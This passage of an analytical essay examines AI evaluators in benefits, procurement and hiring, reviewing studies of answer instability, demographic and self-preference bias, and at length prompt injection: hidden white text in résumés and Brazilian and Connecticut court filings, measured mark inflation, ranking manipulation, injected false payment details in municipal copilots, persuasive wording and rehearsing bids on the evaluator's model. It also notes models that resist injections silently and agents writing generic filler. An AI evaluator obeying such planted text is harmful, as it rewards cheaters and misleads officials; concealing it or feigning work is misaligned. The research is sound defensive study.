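Minutes saved are easy to count, but they don't measure how many claimants get the wrong answer. One of the few studies on real files comes from a Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families' cases stayed open so long. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes using a language model to pick out caseworkers' notes relevant to the goals in each family's plan. The model could flag progress or a gap in the work, but it missed turns in a case that a trained social worker would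 recognise by judgement, which is where the staff most wanted help. Because the notes were so sensitive, the researchers used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model small enough to run on the agency's own computers. Today's best models might do much better, but agencies with sensitive files may not be free to use them.

### The same file twice

An AI agent can give different answers to the same question, and a benefit office can measure how often it does. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three leading models 500 questions drawn from real court cases, each asking which of two parties should win. The models sometimes switched sides when asked the same question again, even on settings meant to make their answers as predictable as possible. The questions were hard and the models are now old, so the rate today may be lower. Benefit offices should still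 check, because hard questions are where they would want an agent to use discretion.

Benefit offices could also use an agent's inconsistency to find borderline claims. Suppose an agent would grant such a claim in 60% of runs. If the office runs the agent once, the claimant's income depends on luck. If the office runs it ten times and sends any split result to an official, the official will almost certainly see the file, because the chance that all ten runs agree is about 0.6%. A clear claim that the agent would grant in 99% of runs has a 90% chance of being granted without an official's review.

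The runs can all agree and still be wrong, just as MiDAS was consistently wrong even though fixed code gives the same answer every time. An agent reading the woman's file under Robodebt might have noticed that she had reported losing her job and asked her former employer for the dates. But a whistleblower in the Australian department said that staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. An agent given the same instruction would probably have obeyed it in every file.

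### Letting an agent grant but never refuse

One proposal would let an agent approve a claim or pass it to an official, but never refuse it. Such an agent couldn't have issued a Robodebt demand or a MiDAS fraud finding. It would have helped Dutch parents less, because it would have passed their cases to officials who were themselves enforcing the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

The Dutch compensation scheme has worked much like this, with people rather than AI. Parents who passed a quick first test were entitled to €30,000, and those who failed it still received a full assessment. By March 2026, 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, had failed the quick test but passed the full one, and they would have received nothing if the quick test had been final.

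The same scheme may also show what generosity costs. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. These parents had said that the tax authority stopped their allowance without first writing to them. Records of the letters existed, but ministers did not let assessors use them.

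In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejected NRC's account. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. She also refused to reassess anyone or ask for money back. In 2017, as a legal adviser at the tax authority, Palmen wrote the internal memo about the childcare system's faults that her superiors ignored, so she has reason to be wary of reclaiming money from parents. If NRC is right, the ban on checking the records caused much of the waste. An agent that may only grant claims or escalate them to an official can still read the records and escalate doubtful claims.

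An office can calculate how sure an agent should be before approving a claim. If an official's review costs $100 and a wrong payment costs $2,000, the agent should approve whenever the chance of a mistake is below 100/2,000, or 5%. Over 10,000 approvals, the office would save $1 million in reviews and lose at most $1 million to wrong payments, if the agent judged those chances correctly. For a disability pension worth $200,000 over a lifetime, even a $1,000 review is worthwhile unless the chance of a mistake is below 0.5%. Agents that can only approve therefore suit small, short payments much better than pensions. This calculation leaves out the harm that waiting does to claimants, which would justify approving somewhat more claims.

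Waiting for a decision can be as bad as a refusal, because claimants go without money either way. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In Michigan, auditors found that by December 2022 the unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. An office could pay people while they wait, but if it then reclaims the money from those whose claims fail, it creates the kind of debts that ruined Dutch parents.

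An agent that never refuses a claim can still discriminate by delaying some claims. If it approves 90% of valid claims from one group on the day they arrive but only 60% from another, the second group waits far longer, and nobody receives a refusal they could appeal. When the budget is fixed, as with public housing, approving one family also pushes another further down the waiting list.

Fraud would do political damage as well as lose money. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a gang had been bringing people to the country to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare subsidies, then go home and split the money with the ringleaders. The tax authority had been paying nearly everyone who applied, with minimal checks. The outcry helped push the authority into the anti-fraud campaign that ruined thousands of honest parents.

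## Can bidders and applicants manipulate an AI evaluator?

The gang that defrauded the Dutch tax authority had to give it false facts, such as an address where the claimant didn't plan to live. With an AI evaluator, applicants can also submit true facts and try to influence how it judges them. In experiments, crude attempts have changed the best models' judgments very little and those of some cheaper models a lot. Text that hides nothing may work better, but there is much less evidence about it.

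### Every sentence can affect the mark

Fixed code that awards a contract to the lowest compliant bid reads only the price and a few yes-or-no fields, so nothing else in the bid can change the award. A bidder can still lie in those fields, but an auditor knows which ones to check.

An AI evaluator reads even page 40 of a bid, which is the main reason for using one. The office's software typically extracts the bid's text, adds it after the office's instructions and gives the language model everything as one long text. Developers train models to obey the instructions and treat the bid as material to judge, but this training isn't fully reliable, and a model will sometimes follow a sentence in the bid as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call such a sentence a prompt injection when someone puts it there on purpose. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, observes that a résumé screener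 relies on a document from the person it is assessing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same weakness in grant applications.

Human evaluators see only what appears on the page, but a PDF can also contain white text on a white background or letters too small to notice. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, quoted in Techdirt's *prompt injection*, warned that an AI assistant "reads the full text layer rather than only what appears to the eye".

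Hidden instructions are the crudest method. Applicants can also include openly persuasive text, such as a claim that an expert has approved their plan. If they know which commercial model the office uses, they can buy access to it and have it mark their drafts until one scores well.

### Hidden text in real applications and court filings

The best evidence of how often people try to manipulate an AI evaluator comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Their detector searched for text that a computer could extract but a person could hardly see, then used a language model to judge whether the text looked like deliberate manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Hand checks suggested that about one in seven of these was a false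 alarm, caused for example by a leftover watermark.

Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden content such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert, but no hidden instructions. Based on the shares Zhang and colleagues give, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions telling the AI system what to conclude. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, probably to get past software that searched for particular words.

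*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, probably in the number of résumés with hidden text, since their share fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% over the same period. If so, the platform was handling about ten times as many résumés by the end, which would explain all of the growth.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden text worked, because their data contained no hiring decisions and they didn't want to experiment on real applicants. Some applicants may not have known that their résumés contained hidden text, since people share templates that already include it.

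Court cases are better evidence of intent, because judges can question the people responsible. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais for a sentence written in white on a white background (Lrytas, 2026, *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI*). The sentence was a request for only superficial scrutiny of their filing, and the court's own AI flagged it (Tom's Hardware, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*). In June Brazil's National Council of Justice approved guidance on hidden commands (Macia, 2026, *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições*).

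The guidance didn't end the practice. In September the Supreme Court's technology staff alerted a justice to the court's first case, in a woman's appeal over her annulled appointment to the Minas Gerais state prosecutor's office. Her lawyer had hidden over 400 words of argument in the appeal, along with the result he wanted. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer admitted it and said his client hadn't known. Two justices voted to fine him 3,242 reais. One of them, Cristiano Zanin, said he doesn't use AI to analyse cases, so an AI system may never have processed the appeal.

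Within a week, a Supreme Court justice had fined another lawyer 5,000 reais for using prompt injection (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). By November, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*).

In Connecticut, a litigant without a lawyer hid tiny white text telling any AI system to favour the litigant's side. A person noticed odd white spaces in the document and found the text (Tom's Hardware, *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*). The judge compared it to a private message to the court that the other side can't see (Thomson Reuters, *When a filing says one thing to the judge*). The litigant responded by hiding more text, and the court then banned the litigant from filing electronically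 (Antipov, 2026, *Первый прецедент промпт-инъекции в иске*). These counts leave out people who hide their text better or whose readers never look for it.

### How far hidden instructions raise a mark

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions in about 40,000 gradings. AI models marked 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers out of ten on criteria such as structure and use of evidence. Each model graded each paper ten times without a hidden instruction and ten times in each of six versions that contained one. The instruction demanded full marks, in either one sentence or a long paragraph, and appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper.

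Across three leading models of the time, injections raised marks by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's marks hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro gave the longer papers over ten percentage points more when the long paragraph came at the beginning or in the middle, but the paragraph had no effect at the end. Injections raised marks from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

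The leading models rarely mentioned the injections, even when they resisted them. They mentioned them in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0.1%. An office using a model that resists injections without reporting them would award fair marks but wouldn't learn who had tried to cheat, so it couldn't punish them or warn other offices.

The models in these trials are no longer the newest, but one small test from November 2026 suggests that their successors still act on some hidden text. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026), two current AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared answers to an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a hidden sixth. Both noticed something odd about the document but answered the sixth question anyway. Solving an extra problem is harmless, and the test did not measure whether hidden text can inflate marks. But it suggests that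 a model that would refuse an order to give full marks might accept hidden text that looks like part of its assignment.

Other experiments show much larger effects on weaker or unprotected systems:

- In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), one added sentence raised essay marks by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. The gain ranged from 2 to 16 points, and the grading prompt had no protection.
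- *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) had a model review 1,441 research papers. A request for a positive review raised the average rating by only about 0.35, to 7.21.
- In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), most models responded clearly to injections, but a few hardly reacted. Even without injections, the models rated papers much more generously than human reviewers did.

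Generous marking can make an evaluator look more robust than it is, because an injection can't add much to a mark that is already high. Wanjura and colleagues avoided this problem by anchoring their marks near the middle of the scale.

An injection can also lower a score. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid a demand for rejection in 484 papers that a leading conference had accepted. A Llama 3 model running on a laptop scored the papers an average of 6.2 points out of ten lower when the demand was in English, and 4.2 points lower when it was in Chinese. The demand had almost no effect in Arabic. A bidder can't normally write in a rival's bid, but an agent that also reads references, delivery reports or web pages about each firm may read text that a rival wrote.

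Small models are a particular concern for public bodies because offices with very private files, like the Canadian child welfare agency, may end up with the evaluators that are easiest to manipulate.

### When several applicants do it

A hiring manager usually wants to know which applicant is best rather than what each one scored. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job. Some résumés contained an added sentence that either praised the applicant or told the model to rank the applicant first.

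When all ten applicants were equally qualified and only one résumé had the sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that applicant about four places higher. An average applicant starts between fifth and sixth, so a gain of four places puts them near the top nearly every time. The effect was smaller with GPT-4o mini, where praise raised the applicant by less than one place and a command raised them by 2.4.

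In a second pool, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. With DeepSeek, a command in a weaker applicant's résumé raised that applicant 6.5 places on average. If the model would otherwise have ranked the five stronger applicants first, the weaker ones would have averaged eighth place, so the command moved them past nearly everyone above them. Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker applicants could occasionally overtake stronger ones, which understates this result.

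The benefit shrank as more applicants added the sentence. With DeepSeek and equally qualified applicants, it had almost disappeared once eight of the ten did so. It has to disappear when all ten do, because they can't all move up.

Honest applicants could still do badly. If eight applicants use the sentence and all finish above the two who don't, then on average each of the eight gains only one place, while each honest applicant falls four. An applicant who expects most rivals to cheat would have good reason to cheat too, to avoid losing their place.

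### False figures in a benefit claim

Benefit offices would more often use AI to prepare a file for an official than to rank claimants. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built an assistant for three real municipal aid schemes, including a housing allowance for young people. The assistant summarised each file, checked the requirements, chose a department and proposed a decision. They tested it in August 2026 with four small current models, using files that didn't qualify for aid.

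Without defences, 15.8% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied with the attacker's goal. Attempts to make the assistant send a file to the wrong place succeeded 38% of the time, and attempts to insert false payment or contact details 26%. A dishonest adviser who fills in forms for claimants could use false payment details to divert their money. None of the 100 attempts to make the undefended assistant propose aid for an unqualified applicant succeeded. On honest files, by comparison, the undefended assistant got at least one field wrong about a fifth of the time.

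Across all the tests, attacks in the application's visible free text succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for attacks in hidden text and file metadata. Searching for hidden text, such as white letters, would therefore miss the more successful attacks.

Some attacks contained no instruction. Suppose a claimant correctly declares a monthly income of €1,900 on the form, which is over the limit, but an attached letter mentions €1,300. The assistant may put €1,300 in its summary, and a busy official who reads only the summary may approve the claim. Attempts to falsify the summary succeeded only 8% of the time, and Cisneros-González and colleagues think the true rate may be lower, because the model that scored the attacks tended to overcount these successes. But a filter that cut misrouting from 38% to 2% made no difference to false summaries. An income figure doesn't look out of place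 in an application the way a command does.

### Persuasive wording

Applicants can also try to win the evaluator over, as they would a person. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked 14 models to give marks out of five to wrong answers to mathematics problems. They added persuasive remarks to the answers, such as flattery or a claim that most people agreed with the answer. These remarks shouldn't have affected the mark, but every model was susceptible to some of them.

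The largest average increase in marks was 8%, from about 3.9 to 4.2 out of five. GPT-4o resisted best, but the marks it gave still rose by up to 4.2%. The most effective technique was suggesting that the model had approved similar reasoning before, and combining techniques added to the effect. Larger models weren't much better at resisting, and warning the models about persuasion helped only partly.

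Appeals to pity mostly failed and sometimes lowered the mark. A benefits agent can't ignore such appeals, though, because it may have to judge hardship. If the office tells it to disregard emotional stories, it may also disregard a claimant whose pay records were lost in a flood.

The models in this experiment are older than those in the grading trials, so current ones may resist persuasion better. But wording could influence the marking of a bridge maintenance plan more than the marking of a student's sum, because a plan has no single correct mark.

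### Rehearsing on the evaluator's own model

If the city uses a commercial model to evaluate bids, a bidder can ask the same model to mark 50 drafts before the deadline, which it can't ask of a human evaluator. Zhang and colleagues paid about 1.3 cents for GPT-5 to read a whole résumé and its page images. If a bid costs a hundred times as much to read, marking 50 drafts would still cost about $67.

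The gain depends on how much wording alone moves the mark. Suppose 50 drafts describe the same work, and their marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three, so about two-thirds fall within three marks of the average. The best of the 50 will then be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average:

Expected gain = 2.25 × 3 ≈ 6.7 marks

With 1,000 drafts the gain rises only to about 9.7 marks, because each further draft is less likely to beat the best so far. If the marks vary only because the model gives the same draft a different mark each time, choosing the draft with the highest mark gains nothing, since that draft is no more likely than the others to score well when it is marked again. A careful bidder would mark each draft several times to check whether some consistently score higher.

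These figures are invented. Baxi and colleagues list repeatedly optimised text among their experiment's omissions, and the size of the effect on real bids remains unknown. An office could estimate how much wording matters before it buys an evaluator. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes a suitable method, which produces four alternative versions of each of 102 applicant profiles, for example with padding or a more polished style, while keeping the relevant facts the same. The spread of marks across versions would show how much a bidder could gain by repeatedly rewording its bid.

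Some rehearsal benefits the public. If a bidder learns from the model that the bid has no timetable for repairs and adds a realistic one, the city gets a better plan. Rehearsal becomes a problem when the bidder keeps the same plan and searches for the phrasing that earns the highest mark. An evaluator would struggle to tell which happened from the finished bid, which contains no hidden text or instructions.

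If a city published its agent's instructions in draft, as Caputo's analogy suggests, bidders could use them to build a more accurate copy of the evaluator and rehearse their bids against it. Keeping the instructions secret wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because a firm with a contact in the purchasing office might get them anyway, while its rivals would have to guess.

### Would it be enough to win a contract?

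Under the 60/40 formula in the worked tender, firm B needs about 14 extra quality marks to win at 110 against firm A's 100. Essay grades are only a rough guide to bid scores, but if the measured effects carried over, they would let B charge this much more than A and still draw level:

| Method and model | Marks added, out of 100 | B's highest price at 60/40 | B's highest price at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
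| Hidden instruction, average of leading models (Wanjura and colleagues) | 2.6 | 101.8 | 100.3 |
| Persuasive wording, largest effect (Hwang and colleagues) | 5.6 | 103.9 | 100.6 |
| Hidden instruction, Gemini 3 Pro in the worst conditions (Wanjura and colleagues) | 10 | 107.1 | 101.1 |
| Hidden instruction, GPT-4o mini (Wanjura and colleagues) | 20 | 115.4 | 102.3 |

Only the last effect is clearly large enough for B to win at 110. But at 60/40, even the smallest effect could decide a contest between firms whose prices differ by less than 2%. At 90/10, none of them would offset a 3% price difference, which supports the case for rigid rules.

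An average may also not show how often an injection would change the award. An injection that adds 2.6 marks every time would never win the contract for B at 110. One that adds 26 marks in a tenth of evaluations and none in the rest has the same average, but would win the contract one time in ten. In the school essay experiment, some essays gained eight times as much as others. Before relying on an evaluator, a city would need to know how often an injection adds 14 marks or more.

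### Compared with bribing an official

A firm that wants to bribe an evaluator has to find the right person, make an offer and trust that person to keep quiet. It has to do this again at each new office, and anyone it approaches might report it. An injection requires no contact with anyone. A firm can put the same paragraph in every bid, and if it works on one model, it may work in every office that uses that model. Dismissing one corrupt official doesn't stop others from taking bribes, but once the supplier fixes the model's weakness, the paragraph may stop working everywhere.

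Bribing an evaluator will often move an award much further than hiding instructions for the model in a bid. A corrupt evaluator can read both bids, work out that bidder B needs 14 marks to win, and award exactly that many, with a plausible reason for each. A firm that hides text in its bid usually can't see bidder A's price or know whether the model will follow the hidden instructions.

Hidden text also leaves better evidence than a bribe, which may leave no written record. The injected text stays in the file, so an auditor can search years of old bids for it in an afternoon, and the bidder will have trouble explaining why a maintenance plan contains invisible writing. But as the résumé templates show, hidden text doesn't prove that the person who submitted the file put it there.

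Whether fines deter people depends on how often offices catch them. Suppose a contract would bring a profit of $200,000, and an injection changes the award in the bidder's favor in 2% of tenders. The injection is then worth an average of $4,000 per bid. A fine of $16,000, about what the two Brazilian lawyers had to pay, would outweigh that gain only if the office caught more than one attempt in four. Banning the firm from future tenders would be a much stronger deterrent.

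Neither penalty would do much about persuasion or rehearsal, which may not break any rule. Firms have long paid people to write impressive bids, but human evaluators differ from one another, so a bidder has to guess what will impress them. A bidder who can pay to use the city's AI evaluator can test drafts on it instead.

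## What AI evaluators favour when nobody manipulates them

Even without personal ties to applicants, an AI evaluator can prefer one to another for a bad reason. Both its initial training on human writing and its developers' further training can give it preferences that nobody intended. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where economists have long sent employers matched applications that differ only in a name or an age. Researchers now run the same paired tests on models. Newer models mostly don't share human recruiters' preference for White applicants, and some reverse it, but many favour younger applicants and some favour their own writing.

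### Applications written by an AI model

Many applicants now write with the same models that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new opening summaries for 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common. A model acting as evaluator then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the one it judged stronger, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

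GPT-4o and four other large models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries over human-written ones, after Xu and colleagues allowed for measurable differences in quality. The bias is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one, so a bias of 82% means that GPT-4o would pick its own about 91% of the time. In simulated contests for interviews, applicants who had used the evaluator's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who had written their own, depending on the occupation.

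Newer evaluators that see the whole application seem to favour their own writing much less. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 500 applicants. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications out of ten. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the model whose writing they liked best scored 0.45 points above the average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

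With the CV in view, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, at 0.22 of a point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. By comparison, strong applicants scored 2.25 points more than moderate ones on their CVs alone. In the worked tender, 0.22 of a point would be worth about two of the 14 quality marks firm B needs.

Small preferences can still decide cases near a cutoff. In the worst combination that Pagan and colleagues tested, strong applicants used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, and weaker applicants used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 1.8 of the 25 strong applicants lost their places because of the difference in writing tools. About two in 25 lost their places even when everyone used the same model. All nine evaluators favoured letters whose content resembled the job advert, and a few such measurable features explained nearly all of the differences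 between writers.

The new study compared only letters written by AI models, so its evaluators may still mark down people who write their own. That would matter in procurement too, where a small builder who writes a plain bid may compete with a firm whose bid was written by the same model the city uses.

Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions with known answers and adjusted for each evaluator's uncertainty. After this adjustment, five of the models showed no preference for their own answers on mathematics problems, but seven still preferred their own on a general knowledge test. The harm to an applicant who loses an interview is the same either way, but poor judgement would call for a more capable evaluator rather than one that can't recognise its own style.

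### Names, sex and age

The standard for comparison is an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent over 83,000 invented job applications to large US companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that distinctively Black names lowered the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 2.1 percentage points, when the usual chance was around 25%.

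Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the same design to test 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job adverts and decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White and male applicants. None of the later models did so to a statistically significant degree, and most favoured Black and female applicants.

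In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) showed ten openly available models, all from 2025 or later, a vacancy and asked them to choose between two applicants. The researchers changed one applicant's graduation year to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The models tended to choose younger applicants, as well as Black and female ones.

| Evaluators | What differed | Who gained | Size of the gap |
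|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at 108 US companies (Kline and colleagues) | Race suggested by name | White applicants | 2.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 (Gao and colleagues) | Race suggested by name | White applicants | 2.1 points |
| 13 models from 2024 or later (Gao and colleagues) | Race suggested by name | Black applicants, or neither group | Up to 3.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 (Gao and colleagues) | Sex suggested by name | Men | 1.9 points |
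| 12 models from 2024 or later (Gao and colleagues) | Sex suggested by name | Women, or neither group | Up to 5.8 points |
| Ten open models from 2025 or later (Bone and colleagues) | Age suggested by graduation year | Younger applicants | 1.2 to 12.7 points |

Developers' training probably explains some of this. Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. After post-training, the models paid more attention to qualifications, but eight of the ten also treated older applicants worse. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of ten points. Developers may have looked harder for bias by race and sex than by age, though the experiment can't show that.

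Not all later models are close to neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex, but GLM-5.1, another recent model, favoured Black applicants by 1.6 points. A public employer that must treat applicants equally can't accept a gap in either direction.

A small average gap can also hide many decisions that depended on a name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or about 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net advantage of three points for Black applicants. Applicants who lost an interview because of their name are not helped when someone else gains one for the same reason.

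Which candidates an AI evaluator favours depends on the question as well as the model. Keita and colleagues asked five older or small models to suggest a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five suggested higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Some of that gap came from wording, because the researchers had described the men with terms such as "technical lead" and the women with terms such as "people manager". In a smaller test that used the same wording for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when it described a senior expert with fairness training.

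A model might therefore select more women for interview and still predict that they will earn less than men, as women do on average in the labour market. A public body with a fixed pay scale would not need this prediction because the scale sets the salary.

Short test prompts may understate bias. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the hiring process. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing names would prevent some of this bias, but it can also change the scores. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored the same résumés lower when they included a name, whether male or female, and others scored them higher.

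### The order of the applicants

An evaluator's choice can also depend on which application it reads first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes tests of four models on 210 résumés for jobs in fields such as law, medicine and education. Swapping the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model selected.

Longer lists may make this worse. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models were better at finding the right résumé when it appeared near the start. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which didn't use hiring data, models increasingly chose early options as the list grew, although the right answers were evenly spread. This tendency was strongest in the smaller models.

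If a city gives its agent the bids in alphabetical order, Abbey Paving could have a slight advantage over Young Paving in every tender. This bias is easy to find and reduce. An office could do what Bone and colleagues did and run every comparison ten times in each order, so that neither applicant gains from being first.

### Why a model's bias is easier to find than a recruiter's

Suppose a recruiter calls back 25% of White applicants and 23% of equally good Black applicants. Researchers would have to send that recruiter about 15,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. Kline and colleagues sent fewer than 800 to each company on average. They could measure discrimination across all the companies far more precisely than in one recruiter.

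Running the same test on a model would cost about $200, at the 1.3 cents a résumé that Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5. Every employer that uses the model with the same instructions could then rely on the result.

Developers can also change a model's hiring preferences faster than a society can change those of its recruiters. Field experiments in 30 countries found that hiring discrimination by race and ethnicity changed little over time, according to a review cited by Keita and colleagues. OpenAI's models went from favouring White applicants to showing no clear preference in under three years, and the next release could introduce a new preference just as quickly.

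Testers can still miss a bias if they average results across different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose statistical models score applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones. The Black rate was 90% of the White rate, and US regulators start to suspect discrimination when that ratio falls below 80%. But at about one in ten positions, the ratio was below 80% by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

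### The same rejection at every employer

When employers share a model, an applicant it wrongly rejects at one may also be rejected at the next. Bone and colleagues found that even different models now reject many of the same people. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model had chosen at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

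Most of that increase probably benefits employers, because the models had become better at recognising stronger qualifications. Age bias accounts for a smaller part. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, a difference of 5.6 percentage points.

The pymetrics data show repeated rejection among real applicants. The software rejected about 42% of applications. If each decision had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. When Bommasani and colleagues accounted for the rejection rates of the positions people applied for, they still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

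They found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues, and suggest that it may be specific to screening by a single company. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so several independent recruiters might also reject the same weak ones. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52. People with poor scores mainly had to apply more widely to find a model that would pass them.

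*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared algorithms shut people out at all. If several firms rank applicants identically and each hires one, the first firm takes the top applicant, the second takes the next, and so on. An applicant whom the first firm rejects may still get a job at the third. The firms hire as many people as they would with different rankings, though perhaps not the same people. Even without a shared algorithm, many separate recruiters can share a prejudice.

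This reply works best when employers compete for a limited number of applicants. It doesn't help a disabled claimant, because approving someone else's claim doesn't improve hers. If every benefits office uses an agent that undervalues her kind of evidence, moving to another district won't change the result. Even in hiring, applicants whom a shared bias pushes down the list will wait longest for an offer.

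### What the Workday case has decided

A lawsuit against Workday, an American company whose software screens job applicants for many employers, may help settle who is responsible for such repeated rejections. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Given the 2023 filing date, the case probably concerns older kinds of screening software than the language models in these experiments.

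In 2024 the federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. A software supplier can therefore face such a claim even when its customers do the hiring. In 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over bring their age claims together.

In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act can go ahead (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd", because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states.

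These rulings allowed the claims to proceed but did not find that the software discriminated against anyone. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of about 15,000 people with age claims, so that each would have to sue alone. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. The outcome could matter as much as any ruling on the law, because one person's rejections hardly ever reveal a bias of a few points that is visible across thousands of applications.

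According to Mills, a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so they may not be able to blame the AI's supplier.

### Choosing a model means choosing how it will behave

Models also differ in how much they do when their instructions leave the decision to them. In Kozachek and Srivastava's simulated workplaces, agents with such instructions usually read the records and produced nothing. Google's Gemma 3 never produced anything. Apertus, a small European model, produced something in 90% of its runs, but in over half of them it wrote only generic filler.

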